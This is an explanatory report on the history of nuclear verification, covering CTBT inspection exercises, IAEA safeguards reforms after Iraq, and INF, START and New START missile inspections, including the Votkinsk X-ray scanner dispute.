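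No real inspection has taken place, because inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008) explains that 44 named states must ratify the treaty before that happens. Several have not, including the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and China, which has signed but not ratified it.

The CTBTO has instead practised inspections. In September 2008, inspectors spent about a month at the former Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, acting out an inspection of a fictional state suspected of testing. The organisation then rehearsed parts of an inspection in smaller "build-up" exercises before attempting another full one. According to a CTBTO report, participants at a workshop on these exercises were struck by how complex the inspection system was to prepare. They reviewed the first two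 build-up exercises and made proposals for the third and for the full exercise that followed.

That exercise took place near the Dead Sea in Jordan in November and December 2014. Over five weeks, the inspectors used 15 of the 17 techniques the treaty allows. In November 2026 the CTBTO held another exercise in Namibia, with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

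Field exercises reveal little about whether governments would approve a real inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must vote for one, which UNIDIR calls a "green light" system. The treaty also says that states should first try to clarify their concerns with each other whenever possible. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) asks whether states would agree on when they had tried hard enough, and finds that the negotiators had different expectations of this step. A state that wanted to delay an inspection could presumably exploit the ambiguity.

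### Two small tremors in 2020

In November 2025 President Trump said that Russia and China were secretly testing nuclear weapons. In February 2026 American officials accused China of setting off a nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020. Christopher Yeaw of the State Department said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 700 kilometres away, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Independent experts did not immediately agree. China denied the charge, and NDTV's *How A 2020 Tremor Through Central Asia Unmasked China's Nuclear Secrets* reports that it accused Washington of creating a pretext to resume American tests.

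The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion that day. Eleven days later he added that it had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but that these data alone could not establish their cause. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) notes that the estimated locations lie well over 100 kilometres from the test site. They are also about 60 kilometres apart, and the treaty limits an inspection area to 50 kilometres in any direction, so a single inspection could not cover both.

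The Semipalatinsk formula gives only about 5 tonnes for a magnitude of 2.75, though this is far below the yields it was fitted to. American officials say that China muffled the explosion by "decoupling", which usually means firing the device in a large underground cavity so that less energy enters the rock. If decoupling made the explosion look fifty times smaller, its true yield would have been about 270 tonnes, still below the 500 tonnes at which the CTBTO says it can identify a test. Floyd's first statement is therefore weak evidence that no test took place. The American case is also weak, since the public evidence for it is a tiny signal that fits other explanations. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing in satellite images that settled the matter.

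An inspection soon after the event might have done so. By 2026 the short-lived radioactive gases that inspectors look for would have decayed, so an inspection could not have recovered that evidence even if the treaty had just come into force.

People have long disagreed about whether tests this small matter. According to the Congressional Research Service, some supporters of the treaty think that a test small enough to escape detection could not change the strategic balance, while some opponents think that secret tests could put the United States at a serious disadvantage. Better instruments would narrow the range of yields in dispute. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

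## Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq, 1991

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. All its members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and accept IAEA inspections, called safeguards, to verify this. For about the first twenty years, inspectors mostly checked what governments had told them. After Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light in 1991, they also had to look for activities that governments had not declared.

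### Counting declared material

The inspectors' powers came from INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for its agreement with each state (*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, 1972). Bunn's *International Safeguards* gives its aim as the timely detection of any diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material from peaceful use. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is 0.7 percent uranium-235. Enrichment raises the share to a few percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons.

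Inspectors check nuclear material much as auditors check a warehouse. Over each period, they work out:

*missing material* = *opening stock* + *receipts* − *shipments* − *closing stock*

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 400 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 1,000 and ships 950. It should have 450 left. If inspectors find only 447, the operator has to explain the other 3. Measurement error makes missing material harder to detect at large plants. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

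Inspectors cannot recount everything at each visit, so they check a sample and rely on seals and cameras for the rest. An intact seal on a container shows that nobody has opened it since the last count, and a camera above a storage pool records anyone moving the fuel. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". Once a state breaks it, the old count is of little use and inspectors have to count again.

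The arithmetic works only for material that has been recorded. If a state enriches undeclared uranium in an undeclared building, none of the four terms changes, so the sum still comes to zero. Inspectors on routine visits also went only to agreed points inside declared facilities. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries had wanted such limits to protect their commercial secrets and to keep inspectors from disrupting their nuclear industries.

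The model agreement did let the agency ask for a special inspection at other places if a state's information was inadequate, but before 1991 the agency had never used this power to look for an undeclared site. It also lacked leads. According to an article in the IAEA's own bulletin, no government that strongly suspected Iraq in the 1980s had shared its suspicions with the agency.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

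After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons work and to open any site inspectors wanted to see. The first team set out on 15 May 1991. By then Iraq had supplied a fairly accurate list of its known civilian assets. The list omitted Tarmiya and Sharqat, which Iraq had built to enrich uranium, and Al Atheer, where it planned to develop the weapon itself.

At Tarmiya, Iraq used large electromagnets to bend beams of uranium ions. The lighter uranium-235 ions curve more tightly, so a collector can catch them separately. The United States had used this technique for the Hiroshima bomb and then dropped it as inefficient, and few outsiders expected anyone to revive it. In late June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in early July.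 Inspectors also found minute traces of uranium and plutonium that summer, which helped them reconstruct the programme's scale, timetable and likely purpose, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002). The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, says Iraq might have produced a weapon in late 1993 if the work had gone undetected.

Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited regularly, but in buildings they did not routinely inspect. In 1995 Iraq admitted that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had also planned to extract highly enriched uranium from declared reactor fuel and make a bomb. The declared material was therefore less secure than it appeared from the accounts, since a state can divert it between counts that are months apart.

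The inspectors in Iraq had powers that no undefeated government was likely to accept, so the agency had to work out which of their methods it could still use under an agreement that states sign voluntarily.

### Special inspections and North Korea

The International Atomic Energy Agency made its quickest changes under powers it already had. In February 1992, its governing board reaffirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared sites and asked states to report new facilities earlier. Under the old rule, a state normally had to submit design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could lawfully build most of an enrichment plant before telling the agency. The new rule, modified Code 3.1, requires a state to report a facility as soon as it decides to build one.

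North Korea soon put special inspections to the test. It had joined the NPT in 1985, but inspections began only in 1992. Its government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the Yongbyon nuclear complex with cloths and sent them to laboratories that could date the plutonium. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again. After *t* years, the ratio of americium to the remaining plutonium-241 is

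*e*^(0.0485*t*) − 1

This is about 5 percent after one year and 10 percent after two. The North Korean samples pointed to several dates, which suggested that the country had separated plutonium more than once and might have more than it had declared.

Sampling exposed North Korea's false declaration within months, and American satellite pictures of a suspicious building added to the doubts. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked for a special inspection of two sites that seemed to hold waste from earlier plutonium separation. North Korea refused and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council that April. The special inspection never took place, and North Korea exploded its first nuclear device in 2006.

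The agency's experience in South Africa was much better. South Africa had dismantled six nuclear weapons before it joined the NPT in 1991, and it later opened its production records so that inspectors could reconstruct how much enriched uranium it had made. Participants in *Leading to Strengthened Safeguards, Part 1*, a recorded conversation published by the American national laboratory PNNL, trace the reforms that followed to all three countries.

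### Programme 93+2

In 1993 the agency's staff began Programme 93+2, a two-year effort to develop new methods so that they would have proposals ready for the 1995 NPT conference. Its best-known product was environmental sampling, a more systematic version of what inspectors had done in Iraq and North Korea.

Every nuclear process releases traces of material, however well the operator seals it. The traces settle on equipment and walls, and some reach the surrounding soil, plants and water. A laboratory can measure the enrichment of a uranium oxide particle a thousandth of a millimetre across, which weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram. If an operator has declared enrichment to 4 percent and an inspector's cloth picks up particles at 60 percent, the declaration may be false, or the particles may have arrived on second-hand equipment. Iran gave the second explanation for traces that inspectors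 found in 2003, and the agency later concluded that imported centrifuge parts probably accounted for most of them. A sample that conflicts with a declaration is therefore a reason to investigate, and the investigation may take years.

From September 1993 to March 1995, the IAEA collected trial samples in 11 countries, mostly near nuclear facilities. With help from member states, its staff worked out how to collect and handle water, sediment, vegetation, soil and surface wipes. Laboratories showed they could measure extremely small traces. Several states also hosted trials of a longer declaration covering nuclear research, production and nearby industrial and military sites. According to the IAEA, the form of this declaration was still changing during the trials, so the agency could correct the questions before making them binding.

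In Iraq, inspectors had needed both to recognise nuclear work at sites they could visit and to find sites nobody had pointed out. The sampling trials were good evidence that inspectors could do the first, but weaker evidence about the second, because the trials emphasised short distances around known facilities.

The agency then split the programme in two, as Nautilus Institute's *The Sixth ISODARCO Beijing Seminar on Arms Control* (2015) describes. Part 1 contained measures that existing agreements allowed, such as taking samples wherever inspectors had access. Part 2 contained those that needed new legal authority, such as access to more kinds of places. The board could approve Part 1 without waiting for negotiations over Part 2. Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue, in *The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme*, credit the successful field trials for the board's decision to introduce sampling from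 1996. Sampling began at enrichment plants and hot cells, which are shielded rooms where operators handle highly radioactive material.

A committee of governments negotiated Part 2 in 1996 and 1997, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010). The board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), in May 1997.

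| Repair | Date | Time since mid-1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Board reaffirms special inspections and asks for earlier design information | February 1992 | About 8 months |
| Environmental sampling begins | 1996 | About 5 years |
| Board approves the Model Additional Protocol | May 1997 | About 6 years |
| First protocol takes effect, in Australia | December 1997 | About 6½ years |

The technical work took only part of this time. Inspectors used trace analysis in Iraq in the summer of 1991, and the field trials had ended by March 1995.

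### The Additional Protocol

Under the protocol, a state also declares uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a declared nuclear site, they can enter any building there with as little as two hours' notice. They can take environmental samples on either kind of visit. At Tuwaitha, inspectors could have used these powers to enter the neighbouring buildings. The host can still cover or remove commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can do their work.

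Finding a completely hidden site is still difficult. The protocol allows sampling across a wide region only once the board has approved the method. Until then, inspectors need a reason to look in a particular place, such as a satellite image, an inconsistency in a declaration or a tip from another government.

Approving the model protocol did not bind any state, since each state had to conclude its own. The IAEA's status list, *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, records when states did so. Australia signed on 23 September 1997, and its protocol entered into force within three months. Armenia signed six days later, but its protocol did not enter into force until June 2004. Austria signed in 1998, and its protocol also entered into force in 2004. The board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004, but Algeria did not sign it until 2018, and it was still not in force at the end of 2024.

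By 2024, 33 years after Iraq's secret nuclear program was exposed, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the safeguards agreement, and four had neither. About a quarter of the 188 therefore still lacked the additional protocol, the main change made to safeguards after Iraq.

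### The dispute over judging states as a whole

Once the agency had more information, it changed how it planned inspections. It had previously inspected similar facilities in similar ways, wherever they were. Under what it later called the state-level concept, analysts first ask how a particular country could obtain material for a weapon. One country might divert fuel from a research reactor, while another might build a secret enrichment plant. The agency then concentrates its effort on the more likely routes. It draws on declarations and inspections, as well as satellite images, publications and information from other governments.

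The IAEA explained its changes to safeguards badly. In a commentary, the Carnegie Endowment (2014) reported that governments could not tell whether "information-driven safeguards", "integrated safeguards" and the "state-level concept" were the same thing. Governments also wanted to know whether the agency's investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it meant to use everywhere. A government that expects those methods to be used everywhere may resist an unusual inspection even in a country it distrusts, because it could face the same kind of inspection itself.

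From 2012, Russia in particular questioned the IAEA's use of information from third parties, which can include foreign intelligence, at the agency's board meetings. The General Conference, where all member states vote, asked for an explanation that year. The agency's head replied in August 2013 with *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level*, but many states still had questions. In October 2014, the Russian diplomat Grigory Berdennikov objected to the impression that safeguards were solely the staff's responsibility. He argued that member states had the right to set the main rules, and that this mattered more once the agency made safeguards "tailor-made for each State".

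It is better for the IAEA to test the intelligence that governments supply than to refuse to look at it. Russia's concern about such intelligence was reasonable, since in 2003 the United States cited forged documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. But the IAEA discovered the forgery by checking the documents, and its earlier failure in Iraq came partly from having no intelligence at all.

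When the agency's staff judge each country's circumstances, two countries with identical reactors may receive different inspections, and a country without powerful allies may suspect political bias. Fixed rules avoid this suspicion, but they also let a cheating country know exactly which buildings inspectors will visit, as they did in Iraq.

Some of the argument was about whether the IAEA has the legal authority to check that a state's declarations are complete. A comment in Arms Control Law's *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (2014), a legal blog's reprint of the speech, drew attention to its passages on this question and on intelligence. The 1972 model agreement gives the IAEA the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. That seems to require checking whether the state has declared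 everything. Sceptics can answer that this duty does not by itself give inspectors access to every place where material might be, and the need for an Additional Protocol supports that point.

In August 2014, the IAEA answered critics of its state-level concept with *Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2014). The agency said that the concept operated within existing legal agreements, gave inspectors no new rights and did not replace the protocol, and that accounting for nuclear material remained central. The board took note of the document that September, which one delegation welcomed at the United Nations. At the General Conference the same month, Brazil proposed adding a paragraph based on the discussions, according to the IAEA (2014). The agency kept the concept, but only after two years of consultations and after putting these assurances in writing.

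Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, a group that includes Russian and American experts, say in *IAEA Safeguards* that the concept complicates how the agency makes decisions, manages information and evaluates its own effectiveness. It is easy to check whether inspectors made the required visits to a reactor, but much harder to measure whether they judged a whole country correctly, particularly when they report finding nothing.

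### Iran and the limits of access

Governments still disagree about whether every state should adopt the protocol. According to Hiroshima for Peace, Brazil opposes making it the standard for safeguards because it is voluntary. South Africa, which concluded its own protocol in 2002, wants every state to join but also regards joining as voluntary.

Iran signed a protocol in December 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol provisionally until February 2006, resumed under the nuclear deal of 2015, and stopped again in February 2021, when it also stopped following modified Code 3.1. Inspectors lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, so they no longer know how many centrifuges it has. The IAEA says in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that without the protocol it cannot credibly assure anyone that Iran has no undeclared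 nuclear material or activities.

Until June 2025, inspectors could at least count Iran's declared uranium. Then Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law in July. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). On 20 November 2025, the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information about Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

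A second round of American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026 and stopped inspections altogether. Inspections have since resumed only at the Bushehr power plant, in June and September. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Bushehr was the only site the IAEA had inspected in the quarter before its board's November meeting.

The agency last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms, of which it had verified 432.9. The estimated stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, notes that inspectors should normally verify such material every month. By November 2026 they had not done so for seventeen months. Satellite pictures had shown regular vehicle traffic around the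 entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored some of the uranium, but inspectors cannot determine from such pictures what the vehicles are carrying.

The agency also knows of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never inspected. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

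Iran says it cannot restore normal inspections while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and asked the agency to protect confidential information. These objections are serious, because a government that expects bombing has a reason to hide even lawful facilities when declaring them reveals their locations to an enemy. But they explain only part of the refusal, because the June 2025 strikes left 13 declared facilities untouched and Iran has admitted inspectors only to Bushehr in 2026.

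Iran also denies that it broke its obligations before the attacks. On 12 June 2025, a day before the first strikes, the board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material at several sites, so the attacks cannot explain the finding. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that inspectors had detected uranium traces at those sites. The sampling methods developed after 1991 had therefore worked.

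The board waited fifteen months before acting on it. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). France, Germany, Britain and the United States defended the delay in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), saying the board had given Iran time to make progress on a step the agency's statute required.

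The Security Council can impose sanctions, but Russia can veto new ones. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) endorsed a joint statement that Russia's representative had delivered at the September meeting. Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026) reports that at the end of November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation again rejected the IAEA's inspection demands and called for condemnation of the US-Israeli strikes.

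## Missile inspections from the INF Treaty to New START

The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) inspected each other directly under their missile treaties, without an international agency. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The START treaty of 1991 and New START of 2010 limited long-range missiles and bombers. A limit is harder to check than a ban because inspectors have to know how many missiles there are, whereas finding a single banned missile proves a violation.

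### Practice inspections

In early 1988 the United States set up an On-Site Inspection Agency to send inspectors to Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors around American ones. From 7 April the agency rehearsed inspections at all 31 American missile sites in the United States and Western Europe. *Briefings, Testimony, Decisions*, a chapter of the agency's history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes how American officers played the Soviet inspectors. They spoke Russian, used the site diagrams from the treaty and usually searched each site twice, while observers noted mistakes.

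Two of the agency's colonels wanted to postpone the exercise because several team leaders were unavailable. The agency's director, General Roland Lajoie, refused. A Senate committee had just backed the treaty by 17 votes to 2, so the real inspections might be only weeks away. Robert Yablonski, one of the escorts, later said it was in the American interest to make mistakes at this stage. The escorts learned, for instance, how much they depended on others. They had nine hours to get a Soviet team to a site after the team named it, but the agency owned no aircraft and had no authority over the bases.

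The Soviet Union held similar exercises at its own sites. Such rehearsals teach people to follow procedures and to be inspected. The history mentions no attempt to hide a banned missile and see whether the team found it, so the exercises probably revealed little about how likely inspectors were to miss one.

### The first inspections

Real inspections began on 1 July 1988. American teams had 60 days to compare the Soviet declarations with what they found at 130 sites. Within six weeks they had carried out 108 inspections, according to a Soviet officer quoted by FAS, and Soviet teams had checked 26 of the 31 American sites. Inspectors then watched each side destroy its missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991 (Harahan, 1993, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*). Each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year, and both made all 60 they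 were allowed in the first three years.

By mid-1989 each side had accused the other of about half a dozen minor violations. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that most involved a stray training missile or launcher that spy satellites had spotted. One Soviet complaint was a false alarm about an old West German launcher, which the treaty did not cover.

### The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk

The Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20 at a factory in Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, and planned to keep assembling the SS-25, a long-range missile that the INF Treaty allowed, at the same factory. According to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, this worried the Americans because the two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-25's second stage was longer,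 at 3.07 metres compared with 2.87 metres.

The treaty therefore let up to 30 Americans live at the factory gate for as long as 13 years. They could patrol the fence and check vehicles large enough to hold an SS-20, but they could not enter the plant. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a factory at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile.

The Americans could ask the Soviet side to open a canister eight times a year. Suppose 80 missiles left the factory in a year and 20 of them were disguised SS-20s. Eight random openings would miss all 20 about 9 percent of the time. If only one missile were a disguised SS-20, they would miss it 90 percent of the time. The Americans wanted to X-ray every missile with a machine called CargoScan.

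The two governments agreed on rules for the X-ray machine in December 1989, in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. The image could show the length of the SS-25's second stage, plus 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. Soviet staff would attach radiation detectors to the railcar to confirm that the X-rays stayed within the permitted zone. If an image covered too much, the Americans had to erase it and scan again. If the machine broke down and the Americans could not repair it within four hours, the missile could leave unscanned, unless the Soviet side had caused the fault.

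The two sides still had to choose a type of radiation detector and agree on how to tell whether a poor image meant the machine was faulty. Soviet officials also had to approve the equipment before the Americans could use it, so the prover could delay the method by withholding approval.

In February 1990 the Americans declared CargoScan ready. According to FAS, Soviet officials objected to the arrangements for magnetic-tape data storage, joint operation and X-ray safety. In The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015), the former inspector Justin Lifflander recalls that the Soviets also worried about how the X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and which design details the scans might reveal. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American site commander, answered that the treaty and the memorandum already authorised the machine.

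On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the gate. Peterson's team measured it and asked to scan it, but the Soviet side refused. The two sides agreed to park the railcar in an inspection building, where both watched it for eight days while their governments talked.

Both sides were under pressure. In Washington, Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents cited the delayed scanner as evidence that nobody could verify the treaty. At Votkinsk, the factory faced fines for late delivery, which its staff put at $27,000. Two American columnists claimed that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on unarmed technicians. Lifflander says the guards carried rifles but never pointed them at anyone, and even put them on the floor while the two sides threw a foam football around.

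On 9 March Soviet officials announced that the missile was leaving. Peterson protested that they were denying the United States its treaty rights and asked them to open the canister. The inspectors shone flashlights inside and saw three stages, as expected in an SS-25. The railcar then left without a scan. Two more missiles left later that day after only a manual inspection.

Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. The experts spent five days going through the procedures with the site's operators. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet objections and still let the scanner do what the memorandum required. The Americans were scanning missiles by the end of March. The US government called the incident an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

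The dispute ended quickly partly because both sides knew exactly what they disagreed about. The older right to open a canister also helped, since it let the Americans confirm that at least the first missile was legal.

### From inspectors' problems to agreed procedures

The INF Treaty's standing body, the Special Verification Commission, met in Geneva. According to FAS, problems at the factory gates went first to the two governments and then to the commission. Its members signed the December 1989 memorandum, which took effect the same day. They could amend it in the same way, so they could change procedures without reopening the treaty.

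At Votkinsk, for example, inspectors were supposed to use weight to decide which vehicles to inspect. The commission replaced weighing with a rule that the Soviet side would open every railcar at least 14 metres long that it said did not contain a missile the size of an SS-20 or larger. Either government could return to weighing with six months' notice, once both had agreed on the scales. At Magna, the commission reduced the minimum length of cargo subject to inspection from 3.68 metres to 3.25.

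The memorandum also set rules for checking the SS-25s that the Soviet Union was moving into former SS-20 bases. An SS-25 carried one warhead and an SS-20 carried three, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* reports that in the summer of 1989 an American team measured both types at Soviet bases, and Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. If a later reading differed from the SS-25 benchmark by more than 50 percent, the host had to open the canister. Inspectors could also choose one canister at random for opening, whatever the readings. The Soviet Union could buy one of the American detectors and examine it for 30 days before allowing them on its bases.

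The same kind of commission could also let a probable violation go unchallenged. START prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new missile, the RS-24. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) reports that the two missiles were essentially identical, so START's commission agreed that the RS-24's canister would carry a red box to tell them apart. Washington had apparently decided not to object, and the arrangement let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have.

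The INF Treaty's commission had less success with a dispute that arose after inspections ended in May 2001, when only national technical means remained for verification. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, but the commission did not discuss the technical details until late 2016. The United States did not name the missile until late 2017, and it never showed Russia its evidence that the missile tested from a fixed launcher was the one Russia later put on mobile launchers. The treaty ended in August 2019.

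Even if inspectors had still been in Russia, they might not have settled the matter, because the treaty's procedures were designed for missiles of the 1980s and gave no clear way to determine a new cruise missile's range. Podvig and Woolf conclude that resolving such disputes depends mainly on whether both governments still want the treaty. That seems right, but the experts at Votkinsk could at least examine the disputed machine, while in the later dispute the two governments never agreed on the basic facts.

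### What changed between START and New START

START and New START applied on-site inspection to the long-range missiles that both countries were keeping. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. Baker also finds no known major failure in the INF, START or New START systems, although undetected cheating would not appear in that record.

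| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Twelve types, plus permanent monitoring at missile factories | Two types |
| Main yearly quotas | 28: 15 to check data, 10 to count warheads, 3 at former missile sites | 18: 10 at bases with deployed weapons, 8 at other sites |
| Data exchange | Full update every six months, with notices of changes in between | The same, with a unique identifier for every missile and bomber |
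| Warhead counting | A fixed number for each type of missile | The actual number on each deployed missile, and one for each bomber |
| Data from missile tests | Every test flight, with few exceptions | Up to five flights a year, which the testing side chooses |

Supporters of New START argued that experience had made it possible to hold fewer inspections than under START. Inspectors at a missile base could now check the declared data and count warheads in one visit, where START had required two. By that measure, New START's 10 yearly base inspections counted as 20, and its 8 other inspections brought the total to 28, the same as under START. American officials also said that the number of sites open to inspection had fallen from about 70 across the former Soviet Union to about 35 in Russia, so the number of inspections allowed per site each year rose from 0.4 to about 0.5.

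But inspections also cost money and disrupt military bases, and UNIDIR says the main reason for the simplification was to save money. Both explanations are probably true. Merging two kinds of visit loses little information, although fewer visits mean fewer chances to catch a cheat.

American monitoring at the Votkinsk missile factory continued under START and ended when the treaty expired in December 2009. Under New START, Russia instead had to announce each new missile at least 48 hours before it left the factory, and inspectors could later look for its identifier at a base. After 21 years of monitoring, the Americans arguably no longer needed a permanent presence at the factory.

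Politics better explains why the monitoring ended. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Russian inspectors had left Magna more than eight years earlier, and that Russia was producing new long-range missiles while the United States no longer was. Only Russia still had foreign monitors at a factory gate, so it had good reason to want them gone. The monitors had given the United States its own count of new missiles. After they left, the United States had to rely more on Russia's announcements and on satellites.

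New START required the two sides to share less data from missile tests than START had. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration to engineers. The other side can use these measurements, called telemetry, to estimate how much the missile can lift and how many warheads it can release. Inspectors needed this data under START, which limited the total weight that missiles could lift and assigned each type a number of warheads. New START did neither, so less data was needed to verify it. Russia also had a political reason to want to share less. It was testing new missiles while the United States mostly tested old ones, so full disclosure would have revealed more about Russia's programme.

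Warhead counting for missiles became stricter under New START. START had assigned each type of missile a number of warheads. A missile assigned ten counted as ten even if it carried six, and inspectors checked only that it didn't carry more than ten. Under New START, the host declared the actual number on each missile. Inspectors chose a missile, the host removed its nose cone and covered the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. Both militaries were already used to this kind of inspection from START.

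The rule became looser for bombers. Each counted as one warhead, though an American B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Bombers don't normally have nuclear weapons on board, so inspectors at an airfield would usually have found nothing to count. For an accurate count, each side would have had to open the bunkers where it stores its bombs, and neither wanted to. Experience had not solved this problem, and the negotiators avoided it by counting each bomber as one warhead.

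### The end of inspections

The two governments paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They had carried out 328 by then, about as many as the quotas allowed. In August 2022, after President Biden called for new arms control talks, Russia suspended inspections (Ritter, 2022, *Sometimes Humanity Gets it Right*). Moscow said that Western sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine made it hard for Russian inspectors to travel, which would give the Americans an advantage. Washington denied that anything prevented the Russian inspectors from coming.

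New START's commission was due to meet in Cairo that November to discuss restarting inspections, but Russia called off the meeting. In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia promised to respect the limits but stopped exchanging most of the data, and the United States began withholding its own. For the treaty's last three years, each side had to monitor the other mainly by national technical means.

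New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty has replaced it. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended, Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, written for Russian state media), but that statement contains nothing for inspectors to verify.

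### Keeping the skill

Some of the equipment from these treaties was adapted for other uses. *Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test* (Volberding, Reiter and Khan, 1995) describes a cargo X-ray machine at the Port of Tacoma as a direct descendant of the Votkinsk scanner. People's skills are harder to preserve. According to Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the American inspection agency grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994, when it had several new agreements to prepare for. Inspections stopped for about 16 months between START and New START, a short enough gap for experienced staff to return to work.

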